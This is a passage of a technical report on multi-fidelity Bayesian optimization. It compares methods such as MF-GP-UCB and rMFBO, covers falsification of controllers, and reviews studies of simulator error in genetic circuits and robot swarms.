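4. It makes that run, adds the result to the data and updates the Gaussian process. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the budget runs out.
5. It recommends a plan.

Many acquisition functions divide the expected benefit of a run by the compute it uses. Entropy search, for example, estimates how much a run would reduce uncertainty about which plan is best. Suppose a run of the expensive simulator uses 1 unit of compute and is expected to give 0.6 units of information, while a run of the cheap simulator uses 0.2 units and is expected to give 0.2. The acquisition function selects the cheap simulator because it is expected to give 1 unit of information per unit of compute, compared with 0.6 for the expensive one.

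The last step is commonly to recommend either the plan with the highest predicted expensive score, even if nobody has run that plan in the expensive simulator, or the plan with the highest observed expensive score. Researchers judge both rules by their *regret*, which is how far the recommended plan's expensive score falls short of the best that any plan could get. Regret is calculated from expensive scores, so it doesn't measure errors in the expensive simulator.

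### MF-GP-UCB

Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation*, handle the gap with a single number. Their method, MF-GP-UCB, assumes that the engineer knows a bound ζ such that

$$|g(x)| \le \zeta \quad\text{for every plan } x.$$

It fits a separate Gaussian process to each level. Let μ and σ be the predicted mean and standard deviation, with a subscript for the level, and let β be a number that sets the width of the confidence bands. The method computes two upper bounds for each plan and keeps the lower one:

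$$U_c(x) = \mu_c(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma_c(x) + \zeta, \qquad U_h(x) = \mu_h(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma_h(x),$$

$$U(x) = \min\{U_c(x),\, U_h(x)\}.$$

The first two terms of U_c very likely add up to at least c(x). Since h(x) exceeds c(x) by at most ζ, adding ζ gives an upper bound on the expensive score, h(x). MF-GP-UCB adds an allowance for the gap between the simulators, whereas a penalty would subtract one.

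The next plan to run is the one with the highest U(x). The program runs it in the cheap simulator if

$$\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma_c(x) \ge \gamma,$$

where γ is a threshold, and otherwise in the expensive one. The reason for switching is that more cheap runs can pin down c(x), but even perfect knowledge of c(x) leaves h(x) uncertain by ζ in each direction. With more than two simulators, each has its own ζ and γ, and the program starts at the cheapest and moves up until it finds one whose band is still too wide.

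A smaller threshold γ keeps the search in the cheap simulator for longer. In a test with costs of 1 and 10, this delayed the first expensive run but generally led to better final plans. One choice with some theoretical support is γ = ζ√w, where w is the cost of a cheap run divided by the cost of an expensive one. If ζ is 6 metres and w is 1/100, γ is 0.6 metres.

The *good set* contains every plan whose cheap score is within ζ of the best expensive score. Kandasamy and colleagues prove that nearly all the expensive runs fall in a slightly enlarged version of this set. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and once the budget is large enough, their bound on the regret is the bound for a search that uses only the expensive simulator, multiplied by the square root of the fraction of the search space that the set fills. If the set fills 1% of the space, the bound is ten times smaller.

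Exploits score high on the low-fidelity simulator, so all the serious ones belong to the good set. The method won't mistake them for good plans, but it may have to run the high-fidelity simulator on many of them, and if they fill a large part of the space, it no longer saves computation.

### When the bound is wrong

The four controllers from the earlier example show what happens when ζ is too small. Suppose the cheap simulator's scores are known exactly and a run of one controller gives no information about the others. The largest gap is 6, so ζ should be at least 6.

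| Controller | Cheap score c | Expensive score h | Upper bound, ζ = 6 | Upper bound, ζ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 16 | 11 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 14 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 11 | 6 |

With ζ = 6, the program runs A, B, C and D in that order, and each run replaces the upper bound with the true expensive score. It finds that D is the best but avoids no expensive runs. With ζ = 1, it runs A, B and C. C's expensive score of 7 is then higher than D's upper bound of 6, so the program chooses C and never runs D.

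The gaps of A and B also break the assumption, but they do no damage. If the cheap simulator overrates a plan by more than ζ, U_c is still an upper bound, though a loose one, and the expensive run corrects it. The bound fails only when the cheap simulator *underrates* a plan by more than ζ. If ζ is too small, the method can therefore discard good plans, but this error doesn't make it accept plans that exploit model error.

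Kandasamy and colleagues acknowledge that engineers rarely know ζ, so their software starts it at 1% of the range of the first scores. After each expensive run, the software compares the result with the cheap model's prediction for the same plan. If they differ by more than ζ, it runs the plan in the cheap simulator too, and if the measured gap is still larger than ζ, it raises ζ to twice the violation. In the example, the run of A would reveal a gap of 4 and raise ζ from 1 to at least 6. That would lift D's upper bound to 11 or more, so D would get an expensive run after all. This is partly luck, because the rule only measures gaps at plans that looked good enough for an expensive run, and here a positive gap at A happened to raise ζ enough to cover a negative one at D. If the cheap simulator had been right about A, B and C, ζ would have stayed at 1.

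In one harsh test, the method's cheap simulator returned the expensive simulator's score with its sign reversed. The method did worse than searches that used only the expensive simulator, because it wasted its cheap runs and then needed time to recover, but it eventually reached a low regret.

Another comparison included a naive method that searched at the cheap level for a long time, then ran the resulting plans at the expensive level in order of their cheap scores. Often the regret barely fell once the expensive runs began, and in every such case the method was stuck around the cheap simulator's best plan. An engineer who searches only in the cheap simulator and then reruns the top plans in the expensive one is doing much the same thing. The reruns may well show that the top plans exploit model error, but they won't find a better plan elsewhere.

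### Choosing a run is different from releasing a plan

MF-GP-UCB rates each plan at the top of its plausible range, so uncertainty raises a plan's rating. This *optimism* is sensible for choosing a simulator run, because the engineer can ignore a disappointing result.

Suppose the best expensive score so far is 3, and the model predicts an expensive score for a new plan with mean 3 and standard deviation s. After running the new plan, the engineer keeps whichever of the two is better. The expected score of the one kept is

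$$3 + \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 3 + 0.4\,s.$$

If the engineer builds the new plan without running it, there is no second plan to fall back on, so the expected score is 3 whatever s is. Suppose also that any score below zero means the robot breaks.

| Standard deviation s | Expected best score after a simulator run | Expected score if released untested | Chance of a broken robot if released untested |
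|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 4.6 | 3 | 23% |

Greater uncertainty about a plan makes it more valuable to simulate but more dangerous to build. A search therefore needs an acquisition function for choosing which simulations to run and a separate release rule for choosing what to build. An engineer who uses the acquisition function for both will tend to build the plan whose predictions are most uncertain.

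In the one-run example for discrepancy terms, all three plans scored 5 on the cheap simulator, and the only expensive run, at x = 0, gave a score of 3. The mean plus two standard deviations is 3.00 at x = 0, 4.18 at x = 0.5 and 6.98 at x = 3, so an optimistic search would run the plan at x = 3 next. That run is worth making, but the plan is a poor choice to build, and a rule that recommends the highest predicted mean would also pick it. Only a rule that subtracts enough for uncertainty, or one that requires a measured score from the expensive simulator, picks x = 0.

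Kandasamy and colleagues build the second kind of rule into their definition of regret. A run below the top level yields no reward, and the regret is infinite until the search has made at least one run at the top level. A plan that scores well in the cheap simulator therefore doesn't count until it also scores well in the expensive one.

The distinction is less clear when the top level is a physical robot, because a query can then damage something. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, mention earlier work by Alonso Marco and colleagues that tunes a controller with a mix of simulations and real experiments. If a bad trial wastes only a few minutes in a padded room, optimism is still reasonable. If it could destroy the robot, the engineer should apply the release rule to the queries as well.

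All of these rules treat the expensive score as the truth, so once a plan has a noise-free expensive score, the size of its gap no longer affects its ranking. A plan that scores 14 in the cheap simulator and 9 in the expensive one ranks the same as a plan that scores 9 in both. This is a mistake if both simulators are less accurate for unusual plans, as the example of the good and bad regions showed.

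### A search that falls back on the expensive simulator

Mikkola and colleagues address a different failure, in which a poor low-fidelity model can leave a multi-fidelity search with a worse plan than an ordinary search that spends the same budget on the high-fidelity simulator alone. Their remedy, rMFBO, can be wrapped around any multi-fidelity method that uses Gaussian processes. It runs the multi-fidelity search, which has a joint Gaussian process, alongside a second search that imitates one using only the high-fidelity simulator and has its own Gaussian process.

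In each round, the imitation search proposes a plan x_S for an expensive run, and the multi-fidelity search proposes a plan x_M at some level ℓ. The program accepts the multi-fidelity proposal only if it meets both of these conditions:

$$\sigma_J(x_S) \le \tau_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{I(x_M, \ell)}{\lambda_\ell} \ge \tau_2.$$

Here σ_J(x_S) is the joint model's standard deviation for the expensive score of x_S. I(x_M, ℓ) is the information that the proposed run is expected to give about the highest expensive score, and λ_ℓ is the cost of the run. The user sets the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂.

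The first condition is that the joint model can already predict x_S's score on the expensive simulator accurately, so the search loses little by skipping that run. The second is that the alternative gives enough information for the compute it uses.

- If the proposal passes, the program runs x_M at level ℓ and updates the joint model. It then adds the joint model's prediction for x_S to the imitation search's data, as though it were a measurement. Mikkola and colleagues call this a *pseudo-observation*.
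- If the proposal fails either condition, the program runs x_S in the expensive simulator and adds the result to both sets of data.

The pseudo-observations keep the imitation search close to the path a real expensive-only search would have taken. When τ₁ is zero, the method rejects nearly every multi-fidelity proposal and becomes an ordinary expensive-only search.

The last step, a release rule, applies when the budget is nearly used up. The program considers only plans for which the joint model predicts the expensive score with a standard deviation of τ₁ or less. It picks the one with the highest predicted mean and runs it in the expensive simulator. Without this step, the search might recommend a plan whose high score was only a pseudo-observation.

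With τ₁ = 0.5, the rule excludes one of the three plans above, x = 3, because its standard deviation is 1. Of the other two, it selects x = 0.5, which has a predicted score of 3.24, as the plan to run. If the result is above 3, the engineer can release that plan. Otherwise, the plan at x = 0 is still available, with its measured score of 3.

### What the guarantee is worth

Mikkola and colleagues prove what they call a "no harm" theorem. Let B be the budget, T the number of expensive runs it would pay for, and d the number of parameters in a plan. Let M measure how far a small change in the data can shift the next query. Then, with a probability close to a chosen value q, the regret of rMFBO with enough budget for one extra expensive run is at most

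$$\text{(regret of the expensive-only search with budget } B) + \varepsilon\,\max\{T\,M\,d^{\,T+1},\ 2\},$$

provided that

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{-2\ln(1-q)}}.$$

For ε = 0.1 and q = 0.9, this gives a τ₁ of about 0.05.

The extra term grows extremely fast. If M is 1, ε is 0.1 and the score runs from 0 to 1, as it does in Mikkola and colleagues' tests, the extra regret is at most 0.4 with two parameters and one round. With two rounds the limit is already 1.6, more than the whole range of the score, and with six parameters it is 3.6 after a single round. They say that the bound is useful only in the first rounds. It assumes that the program accepts every multi-fidelity proposal, which the second condition prevents, so the method should do better than the bound suggests. Still, the evidence for rMFBO comes mostly from its tests.

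The theorem also assumes that the scores follow the joint Gaussian process and that its kernel is known. If the starting runs miss a rare fault such as the broken joint, a faulty controller may pass both the first acceptance condition and the last step. The final expensive run would still expose it if the expensive simulator keeps the joint together.

### The Hartmann test

The main demonstration uses Hartmann6D, a standard test function with six inputs, as the high-fidelity objective. Each high-fidelity run uses 1 unit of the budget and each low-fidelity run uses 0.2, and the results are averages over 100 repetitions. The low-fidelity source is a biased copy of Hartmann6D in one version of the test and the unrelated Rosenbrock function in the other.

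| Method | Informative cheap source | Irrelevant cheap source |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive runs only | Slower | Reaches low regret |
| Ordinary multi-fidelity search | Faster | Never reaches the low regret of the expensive-only search |
| rMFBO | Also gains from the cheap runs | Stays close to the expensive-only search |

The ordinary multi-fidelity search kept using the cheap source for a large share of its runs, even when that source was useless. Mikkola and colleagues suspect that it spends too many rounds learning that the two sources are unrelated. In another version of the test, they raised the cost of the irrelevant source to 0.8, which left almost no reason to use it, but one multi-fidelity method still spent an average of 82% of its budget on that source.

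rMFBO's protection against a misleading cheap source can slow the search when that source is good. Another test tuned the settings of a program that predicts the progression of diabetes, with 100 decision trees at the expensive level and 10 at the cheap level, which was an excellent guide to the expensive one. rMFBO stayed close to the ordinary multi-fidelity search with one acquisition function, but with another it fell behind in the second half of the budget.

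These tests used sources that are bad everywhere, but a simulator with an exploit is usually accurate for almost all plans. Most of the tests used a kernel that multiplies one part for plans by one part for fidelity levels, so the correlation between the two simulators is the same at every plan. Such a model can't represent a simulator that is accurate for walking and wrong for violent jerking. MF-GP-UCB has the same limitation, because ζ, its bound on the gap between simulators, is the same for every plan. A bound wide enough to cover the jerking will be far too wide for the walking, and the search will run the expensive simulator more often than it needs to.

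### When a cheap model is worth its cost

Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, noted that nobody had systematically evaluated the many choices these methods involve for chemistry. They tested two families of acquisition functions on two synthetic problems, varying how informative and how costly the cheap source was, and then compared the methods with expensive-only search on three real discovery problems. A more recent review, *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), gives the same criterion that their experiments were designed around, which is that a cheap evaluation is useful if it is informative enough about the expensive target relative to its cost.

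Suppose a plan's expensive score has a variance of 1 before any run and a correlation of ρ with its cheap score, and each run adds noise with a variance of 0.01. The information gained from a run is half the natural logarithm of the ratio between the expensive score's variance before the run and its variance after. An expensive run gives about 2.31 nats.

| Correlation ρ | Information from a cheap run | Cheap run is worth it below this fraction of the expensive cost | Variance of h left if c were known perfectly |
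|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.76 | 76% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 35% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 6% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.2% | 99% |

Mikkola and colleagues used a cost of 0.2, which would require a correlation of at least 0.78. In an eight-parameter test by Kandasamy and colleagues, the advantage of their method shrank as the cheap model's cost rose from 1% to 50% of the expensive model's. At 50%, the method did no better than expensive-only search.

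In the bottom row of the table, the cheap simulator's correlation with the expensive one is only 0.1. If it uses a thousandth of the expensive simulator's compute, it still falls below the 0.2% threshold, so an acquisition function that divides by compute will choose it repeatedly. Yet the last column shows that knowing the cheap score everywhere would leave 99% of the variance in the expensive score unexplained. The threshold γ in MF-GP-UCB is one way to prevent these repeated choices, because it forces the search to move to a higher fidelity once the cheap score is well known.

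Zanjani Foumani, Shishehbor and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Fidelity Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization*, describe this trap and warn that it can make the search converge on the cheap source's best plan. They say users often deal with it by adjusting the costs by hand, for example by replacing costs of 1000, 50 and 1 with 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Their method instead uses cheap data only to explore (reduce uncertainty) and expensive data only to exploit (pursue plans that already look good). An inflated cheap score therefore gives a plan no direct advantage.

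The other change is to drop the worst sources before the search begins. The method fits a Gaussian process that gives each source a position z on a small map, and the correlation between two sources for the same plan is

$$\exp\left(-\|z - z'\|^2\right).$$

The correlation between two sources is 0.91 when they are 0.3 apart on the map and 0.02 when they are 2 apart. The engineer can use the map to exclude any source far from the expensive one, without first ranking the sources or assuming that a more expensive source is more accurate.

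Excluding a source makes sense when a simulator is wrong about most plans, but it won't help much with a rare exploit like the broken joint. The starting data will probably miss the exploit, so the two simulators will be very close together on the map and the engineer will keep the faulty one. The engineer may also not want to drop a simulator that is right about nearly every plan.

### Searching for failures

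Safety testers use the same loop for *falsification*, the task of finding situations in which a controller fails. They search over settings of the environment, such as the starting position of a cart or the mass of the pole it has to balance, and the score they minimize is a safety margin. A negative margin means the controller broke a safety rule, for example by letting the pole tilt more than 9 degrees. Any setting that produces a negative margin is a *counterexample* to the claim that the controller is safe.

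Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, linked a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator with Kennedy and O'Hagan's code-to-code model. They chose each run by its entropy-search score divided by the compute it was assumed to need, which they set at 1 for the low-fidelity simulator and 5 for the high-fidelity one. On three small control tasks, this reduced the number of high-fidelity runs by 10% to 24%, but the multi-fidelity search sometimes missed the worst failures. In the spacecraft landing task, where a lower margin means a worse failure, the lowest margin found averaged −0.55 for the search that used only the high-fidelity simulator, compared with −0.49 and −0.36 for two versions of the multi-fidelity search.

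A failure that appears only in the cheap simulator is a false counterexample, and an engineer who tries to fix it is repairing a fault the controller doesn't have. Shahrooei and colleagues (2024) checked the counterexamples from the cheaper simulators and measured the share that were real. This share was higher for searches that mixed fidelity levels than for those that used only the cheaper simulators, by about 26% for the cart and pole, 30% for the lander and 12% for highway driving. If only a quarter of the reported failures are real, each confirmed failure takes an average of four reruns on the expensive simulator, so a more reliable search also saves money on checking.

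Across five tasks, the multi-fidelity search, with two or three simulators, used between 2.7% and 70% less computation per confirmed failure than a search using only the high-fidelity simulator. (The 2.7% figure comes from a task in which cars merge onto a highway. The paper's text attributes it to the two-simulator version, but the discussion fits the three-simulator version better, since that version made half its runs at the highest fidelity.) For the same number of runs, though, the high-fidelity-only search found more real failures in every task except the lander. The multi-fidelity search uses less computation per failure only because most of its runs are at lower fidelity.

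This study also turns disagreement between the simulators into a price. It sets the cost ratio to

$$\frac{\lambda_h}{\lambda_c} = \frac{t_h}{t_c} \times s,$$

where t is the time that a run takes and s is the cosine similarity between the two simulators' paths, averaged over ten runs. If the cheap simulator is 20 times faster and the similarity is 0.9, the program treats it as 18 times cheaper. If the similarity is 0.25, it treats it as only 5 times cheaper and uses it less.

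The idea is simple but has two weaknesses. The joint Gaussian process already accounts for how well the simulators agree, so the formula counts their disagreement twice. Cosine similarity also compares only the direction of two lists of numbers. If every position in the cheap simulator were double the corresponding position in the expensive one, the similarity would be 1, even though a robot that covered 10 metres in the cheap simulator would cover only 5 in the expensive one.

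Rerunning the reported failures removes the false ones but can't reveal failures the cheap simulator missed. The search can find those only where it makes an expensive run. In the merging task, the two-simulator version made only about 17 of its 200 runs (8.3%) on the expensive simulator. A tester who cares more about missed failures than wasted reruns should reserve some expensive runs for settings the cheap simulator rates as safe.

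## How well the signal has worked in tests

Measuring how reliable the warning is requires many plans scored in both simulators and ideally tested in reality. Few data sets have all this, because people mostly use cheap simulators when better information takes too long to get. Two bodies of work come close. One has exact computed scores for thousands of genetic circuits at several levels, but no laboratory results for whole circuits. The other has real results for about a thousand robot controllers, but nobody claims its second simulator is better than the first.

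### Exact scores for 21,362 genetic circuits

A genetic circuit is a group of genes that makes a cell compute a logical function, such as producing a protein only when two chemicals are both present. Each gate in the circuit is a gene whose product switches another gene off. Biologists have published libraries of gates with measurements of each one, and engineers build circuits by choosing gates from a library. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) used five of these libraries, covering three organisms. It scored every choice of gates for two three-gate layouts and two four-gate layouts, a total of 21,362 designs.

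The cheap simulator passes an average signal through the gates' response curves and compares the circuit's weakest "on" output with its strongest "off" output. A second simulator uses measurements of individual cells (cytometry) to account for the variation between them, and each run takes 67 times as much computation as a run of the cheap one. A third estimates how much the circuit slows the cell's growth and takes 2.2 times as much computation per run as the cheap one.

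*Fidelity regret* is the expensive score that an engineer gives up by building the cheap simulator's winner. If x_c is the plan with the highest cheap score and x_h the plan with the highest expensive score, the regret is

$$h(x_h) - h(x_c) = [g(x_c) - g(x_h)] - [c(x_c) - c(x_h)].$$

The right-hand side is the amount by which the difference in gaps exceeds the winner's lead in the cheap simulator. Among the four controllers in the earlier example, A wins in the cheap simulator and D in the expensive one, so the regret is 9 − 6 = 3 metres, or equivalently 8 − 5. A constant offset between the simulators cancels, so regret measures only how much the gaps worsen the choice of plan. Flynn divides regret by the range of the expensive scores, which gives 0 for the best design and 1 for the worst. The controllers' expensive scores span 6 metres, so the normalized regret is 0.5.

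Flynn calculated the regret in 72 cells, each combining a library, a layout and size, and one expensive score. Six cells had no regret and 25 had at least 0.5. The mean was 0.369, compared with an expected 0.541 for a design picked at random, so the cheap simulator helped, but not by much. How much it helped depended heavily on which expensive score the engineer cared about.

| Expensive score | What it measures | Median regret | Median percentile of the cheap winner |
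|---|---|---|---|
| Cytometry quality | Separation of on and off outputs, minus the variation between cells | 0.195 | 93 |
| Cytometry separation | The same separation in units of that variation, whichever output is higher | 0.241 | 94 |
| Growth burden | How well the cell grows with the circuit in it | 0.467 | 55 |

(A fourth score, for the speed of the circuit's response, relies on default values instead of measurements for four of the five libraries.)

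For growth, which the cheap simulator doesn't model, its winner was typically little better than an average design. The rank correlation between its score and the growth score was between −0.26 and 0.26 in every library. The two scores measure different quantities, so a gap between them isn't a sign of model error. Flynn acknowledges that the regret combines the effect of changing the objective with the effect of modeling the same objective more faithfully. Cytometry quality is the fairest test of the kind of gap this report covers, because both simulators then express the separation of the outputs in powers of ten.

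The expensive simulator's scores may also be wrong. They are predictions for whole circuits based on measurements of single gates, and no laboratory built the circuits to check them. One library's published cytometry table also has a misplaced decimal point, giving 0.069681 instead of 0.69681. When Flynn corrected it, the cheap simulator's winner stayed the same, but its regret for cytometry quality fell from 1.176 to 0.879 powers of ten, so about a quarter of the apparent harm from the cheap simulator had come from this error in the expensive simulator's data.

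The order of the gates within a circuit also affects its score, and the 21,362 designs use one fixed order for each set of gates. In eight cells, Flynn scored every order. The regret was still positive in all eight, but it changed by 0.273 on average, and in the worst cell of the study it fell from 0.999 to 0.123, so the individual figures are rough guides at best. The paper is also a single-author preprint without published code or derived data, so other researchers can't easily check them.

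### Whether more optimization makes it worse

Flynn had language models propose designs, showed them the cheap simulator's scores and let them propose again. Average regret rose from 0.602 to 0.742 over five rounds. When a program instead kept the best of several proposals without showing the models the scores, regret didn't rise in the same way, but it was already close to 0.9 for the two models with usable results.

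For one yeast circuit, Flynn scored the same selected designs against two expensive levels. As optimization continued, regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 for growth burden but fell from 0.313 to 0.199 for cytometry separation. So a harder search can bring the engineer closer to the best design if the cheap and expensive simulators agree on which design is best.

Both trends are nearly guaranteed, though, because any search that approaches the cheap simulator's top design must also approach that design's regret. For this circuit, the exact scores put that regret at 0.771 for growth burden and zero for cytometry separation. Regret rises only against growth burden, the score that measures something else, so the comparison can't distinguish an inaccurate simulator from one with a different objective. Flynn nevertheless presents it as isolating the effect of a more faithful model.

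### Predicting the gap where the search ends up

A discrepancy term is useful against exploits only if it predicts the gap for the plans that a search returns. Flynn fitted one with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, and tested it on several kinds of design that it hadn't seen. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average gap of the test designs every time, and negative for anything worse. The ranges are across libraries.

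| Test designs | Cytometry quality | Growth burden |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.520 to 0.972 | 0.898 to 0.988 |
| A circuit layout missing from the training data | −0.036 to 0.887 | 0.780 to 0.976 |
| Top 10% by cheap score, after training on the rest | −1.334 to 0.699 | 0.379 to 0.991 |
| Top 1% by cheap score, after training on the rest | 0.409 to 0.857 | 0.856 to 0.996 |
| Designs that optimizers returned | 0.212 (median) | 0.740 (median) |

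The cytometry correction would have looked good on a random sample from every library. But on the top 10% of designs in the yeast library, the typical error was 34% larger with the correction than without it. The top 1% looks easier than the top 10%, perhaps because the training data for that test include designs that score almost as high, and because the smallest library has too few designs to be included. The figures for returned designs are imprecise because each library had only 4 to 31 of them.

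The growth correction held up much better. Flynn attributes this to the correction's use of two features that can be read directly from a design, so it had to extrapolate less. The transferability approach similarly predicted failure from a gait's height and heading instead of its motor settings.

A reliable correction can still be a poor use of computation. Flynn gave optimizers a fixed computing budget and measured how much of the regret of the cheap simulator's top design they recovered. For growth burden in yeast, 64 expensive runs and a fitted correction recovered 77%, while the cheap score alone recovered 1%. But spending the whole budget on the growth simulator recovered 94%, because its runs take little computation. In an *E. coli* library, the corrected search returned designs worse than the cheap simulator's top design. For cytometry, where a correction would save the most computation,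 64 expensive runs would have needed twice the budget, and Flynn didn't try fewer.

### Warnings that a search can compute as it goes

The simplest warning sign is disagreement among cheap simulators, which can be measured without expensive runs. Flynn built ensembles of cheap simulators with slightly different parameters and found that they did not disagree most about the designs with the largest shortfall in the expensive score. Across 28 cells, the median absolute rank correlation between spread and shortfall was 0.094, and the absolute correlation exceeded 0.3 in only four cells. Even 0.094 overstates how well the warning worked, because taking absolute values counts correlations in the wrong direction as successes.

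Penalizing the spread did more harm than good. Of 608 cautious selections, 61 reduced the regret, 137 increased it and 410 left it unchanged. In the largest library the penalty changed nothing, because every member of the ensemble ranked the same design first. Varying the parameters of a simulator that models only the average signal can't make it account for differences between individual cells or for a circuit slowing growth.

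Some multi-fidelity methods, including MF-GP-UCB, estimate the cheap simulator's bias during the search. Flynn compared four methods' estimates with the exact regret, and the strongest correlation had a magnitude of only 0.293 and the wrong sign. The test used reimplementations of the methods, and with 16 to 20 cells it could reliably have detected only correlations of about 0.6 or more. Still, a weak correlation would not be surprising, because a large constant offset between the simulators makes a bound on the size of their gaps large but causes no regret.

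The alarm in Flynn's study closest to this report's check reruns a sample of the search's current top designs in the expensive simulator and goes off if the two simulators rank the sample too differently. Across nine combinations of library and expensive score, it detected 14.3% to 68.3% of the bad cases, with false-alarm rates of at most 20%. The reruns used 0.09% to 11.57% of the computation needed to score every design in the expensive simulator.

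Suppose 30% of searches are heading for a bad design. With the best of these detection rates and a false-alarm rate of 20%, an alarm raises that probability to 59% and the absence of one lowers it to about 15%, which is useful but far from conclusive. A detection rate of 14.3% is informative only if the false-alarm rate is below 14.3%, and the paper gives only an upper limit of 20%. Flynn also tuned each threshold on the data used to test it, so the alarm would probably do worse on a new library. After accounting for the reruns, acting on the alarm reduced regret in seven of the nine combinations and increased it slightly in the other two.

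### Rerunning the cheap simulator's favourites

Flynn compared policies by their excess regret, meaning regret above the lowest achievable in each case. The best policy used no alarm and no model of the gap between the simulators. It spends 34% of the budget running the cheap simulator's top designs in the expensive simulator, then picks the design that scores highest there.

| Policy | Mean excess regret over 360 cases |
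|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 0.305 |
| Expensive simulator only | 0.034 |
| Rerun the top cheap designs | 0.016 |

The rule beat the cheap simulator in 330 of the 360 cases. Against the expensive simulator alone, it won 161, tied 37 and lost 162, so its better mean comes from smaller losses rather than more frequent wins. Flynn chose the 34% figure using the same 360 cases and had no other library to test it on.

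Rerunning the cheap simulator's top-ranked plans on the expensive one did much less well in tests by Kandasamy and colleagues, where a similar method often got stuck near the cheap simulator's best plan. The size of the search space may explain the difference. Flynn's cells contain between 15 and 4,845 designs, and 34% of a budget of 128 expensive runs is about 43 runs, which is more than the number of designs in the smallest cells. A robot controller with ten continuous parameters has too many possible settings to list, and the best may be one, like controller D, that the cheap simulator ranks too low to be rerun.

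The same problem affects attempts to measure the harm in advance. Flynn found that sampling the designs the cheap simulator ranks highest underestimates the regret, because the sample tends to leave out designs that the simulator wrongly rejects. Random samples also underestimated it, but only by 0.103 on average with 10 designs and 0.008 with 800. An engineer should therefore rerun the top-ranked designs on the expensive simulator to choose a plan, and a random sample to judge the cheap simulator.

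A more elaborate rule measured the overall rank correlation between the two simulators before deciding which to use. Its excess regret was 0.017, no better than rerunning the favourites. In 63 of the 360 cases, a larger sample led the rule to the wrong decision. The overall correlation averages over all designs, so two simulators can agree on most designs and still disagree about the few top-ranked ones. The engineer also has to measure the correlation for the right quantity. For one yeast circuit, the cheap simulator had a correlation of 0.74 with cytometry quality and zero with growth.

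### A second simulator that is different but no better

The circuit study treats its expensive levels as the standard. Researchers at the IRIDIA laboratory of the Université libre de Bruxelles have asked whether a second simulator needs to be better than the first. They study programs that design controllers for swarms of small wheeled robots. One program, EvoStick, evolves neural networks. Others, including Vanilla and Chocolate, assemble behaviours that people have written in advance, such as wandering at random or moving towards a light. In an early experiment, EvoStick's controllers outperformed Vanilla's in simulation but did worse on real robots.

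Ligot and Birattari (2018), in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, reproduced such failures without any robots, although a common explanation for them is that reality is more complex than the simulator. They designed controllers on one simulation model (the design model) and evaluated them on another, M_B. Scores fell on M_B, and some controllers that had been ahead on the design model fell behind.

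M_B is the same simulator with different noise settings. The noise is three times as large in the wheel speeds and 18 times as large in the light sensors, and a robot fails to locate a neighbour 90% of the time instead of 85%. M_B is no more complex than the design model, so the drop can't be due to greater complexity. Ligot and Birattari call a model used in place of reality in this way a *pseudo-reality*.

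M_B was picked by trial and error to reproduce what happened on the real robots, so *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* also reports tests on many models with noise settings drawn at random around the design model. Performance dropped again. A drop alone isn't strong evidence of exploitation, because noisier sensors make a mission harder for almost any controller. The change in ranking is stronger evidence, because it means some controllers depended on the original settings more than others did.

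Ligot (2023) argues in a doctoral thesis that this is the problem that machine learning researchers call overfitting. A program that fits its training examples too closely does badly on new ones, even when the new ones are no more accurate or complicated. Researchers detect this by testing the program on examples kept out of training. In the same way, a search may fit a controller to accidental features of one simulator, and a second simulator can reveal this because the search never used it.

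### A test against real robots

Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, tested the idea using 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies and their scores on physical robots. The controllers covered 18 design methods and 45 missions. Ligot and Birattari predicted each real score separately from the design model, from M_B, and from one model with randomly drawn noise settings.

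The error measure is the squared difference between the predicted and real scores, relative to the real score. The median error was 1.0 for the design model, 0.26 for M_B and 0.41 for the random model. The square roots of these values express the error as a percentage of the real score. The table also gives these percentages for each kind of controller.

| Controllers | Design model | M_B | One random model |
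|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 51% | 64% |
| Evolved neural networks | about 510% | 100% | 126% |
| Assembled from prepared behaviours | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| Written by people | 28% | 24% | 30% |

For a typical evolved neural network, the design model's prediction was about six times the real score. M_B removed most of that error, but the remaining 100% error is still large. Predicting zero for every controller would also give a 100% error, because this measure limits the penalty for guessing too low but not for guessing too high.

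M_B lowered the inflated scores and predicted the others about as well as before, as a useful warning should. Dividing every score by six would also correct a typical neural network, but it would ruin the predictions for the other controllers. Some of M_B's success may come from how Ligot and Birattari chose it, since they had tuned it to EvoStick and Vanilla on two missions that are also in the data. The random model depended less on that choice and still did much better than the design model. Taking the median of 50 random models reduced the squared error further, to 0.295.

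Predicting which of two controllers would do better on the robots was much harder. The table shows how often each prediction was right across 43,520 pairs.

| Pairs | Design model | M_B | One random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Same kind of controller | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| Different kinds | 51% | 67% | 60% |

M_B often correctly predicted that a neural network would do worse than a controller assembled from prepared behaviours. When both controllers were of the same kind, all three predictions were slightly less accurate than chance. Part of the difficulty is that most controllers ran only once on the robots, so luck may have decided which controller scored higher in many close pairs. But a search usually compares plans of the same kind, so these results give more support for using a second simulator to identify design methods to distrust than for using it to pick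 the best plan.

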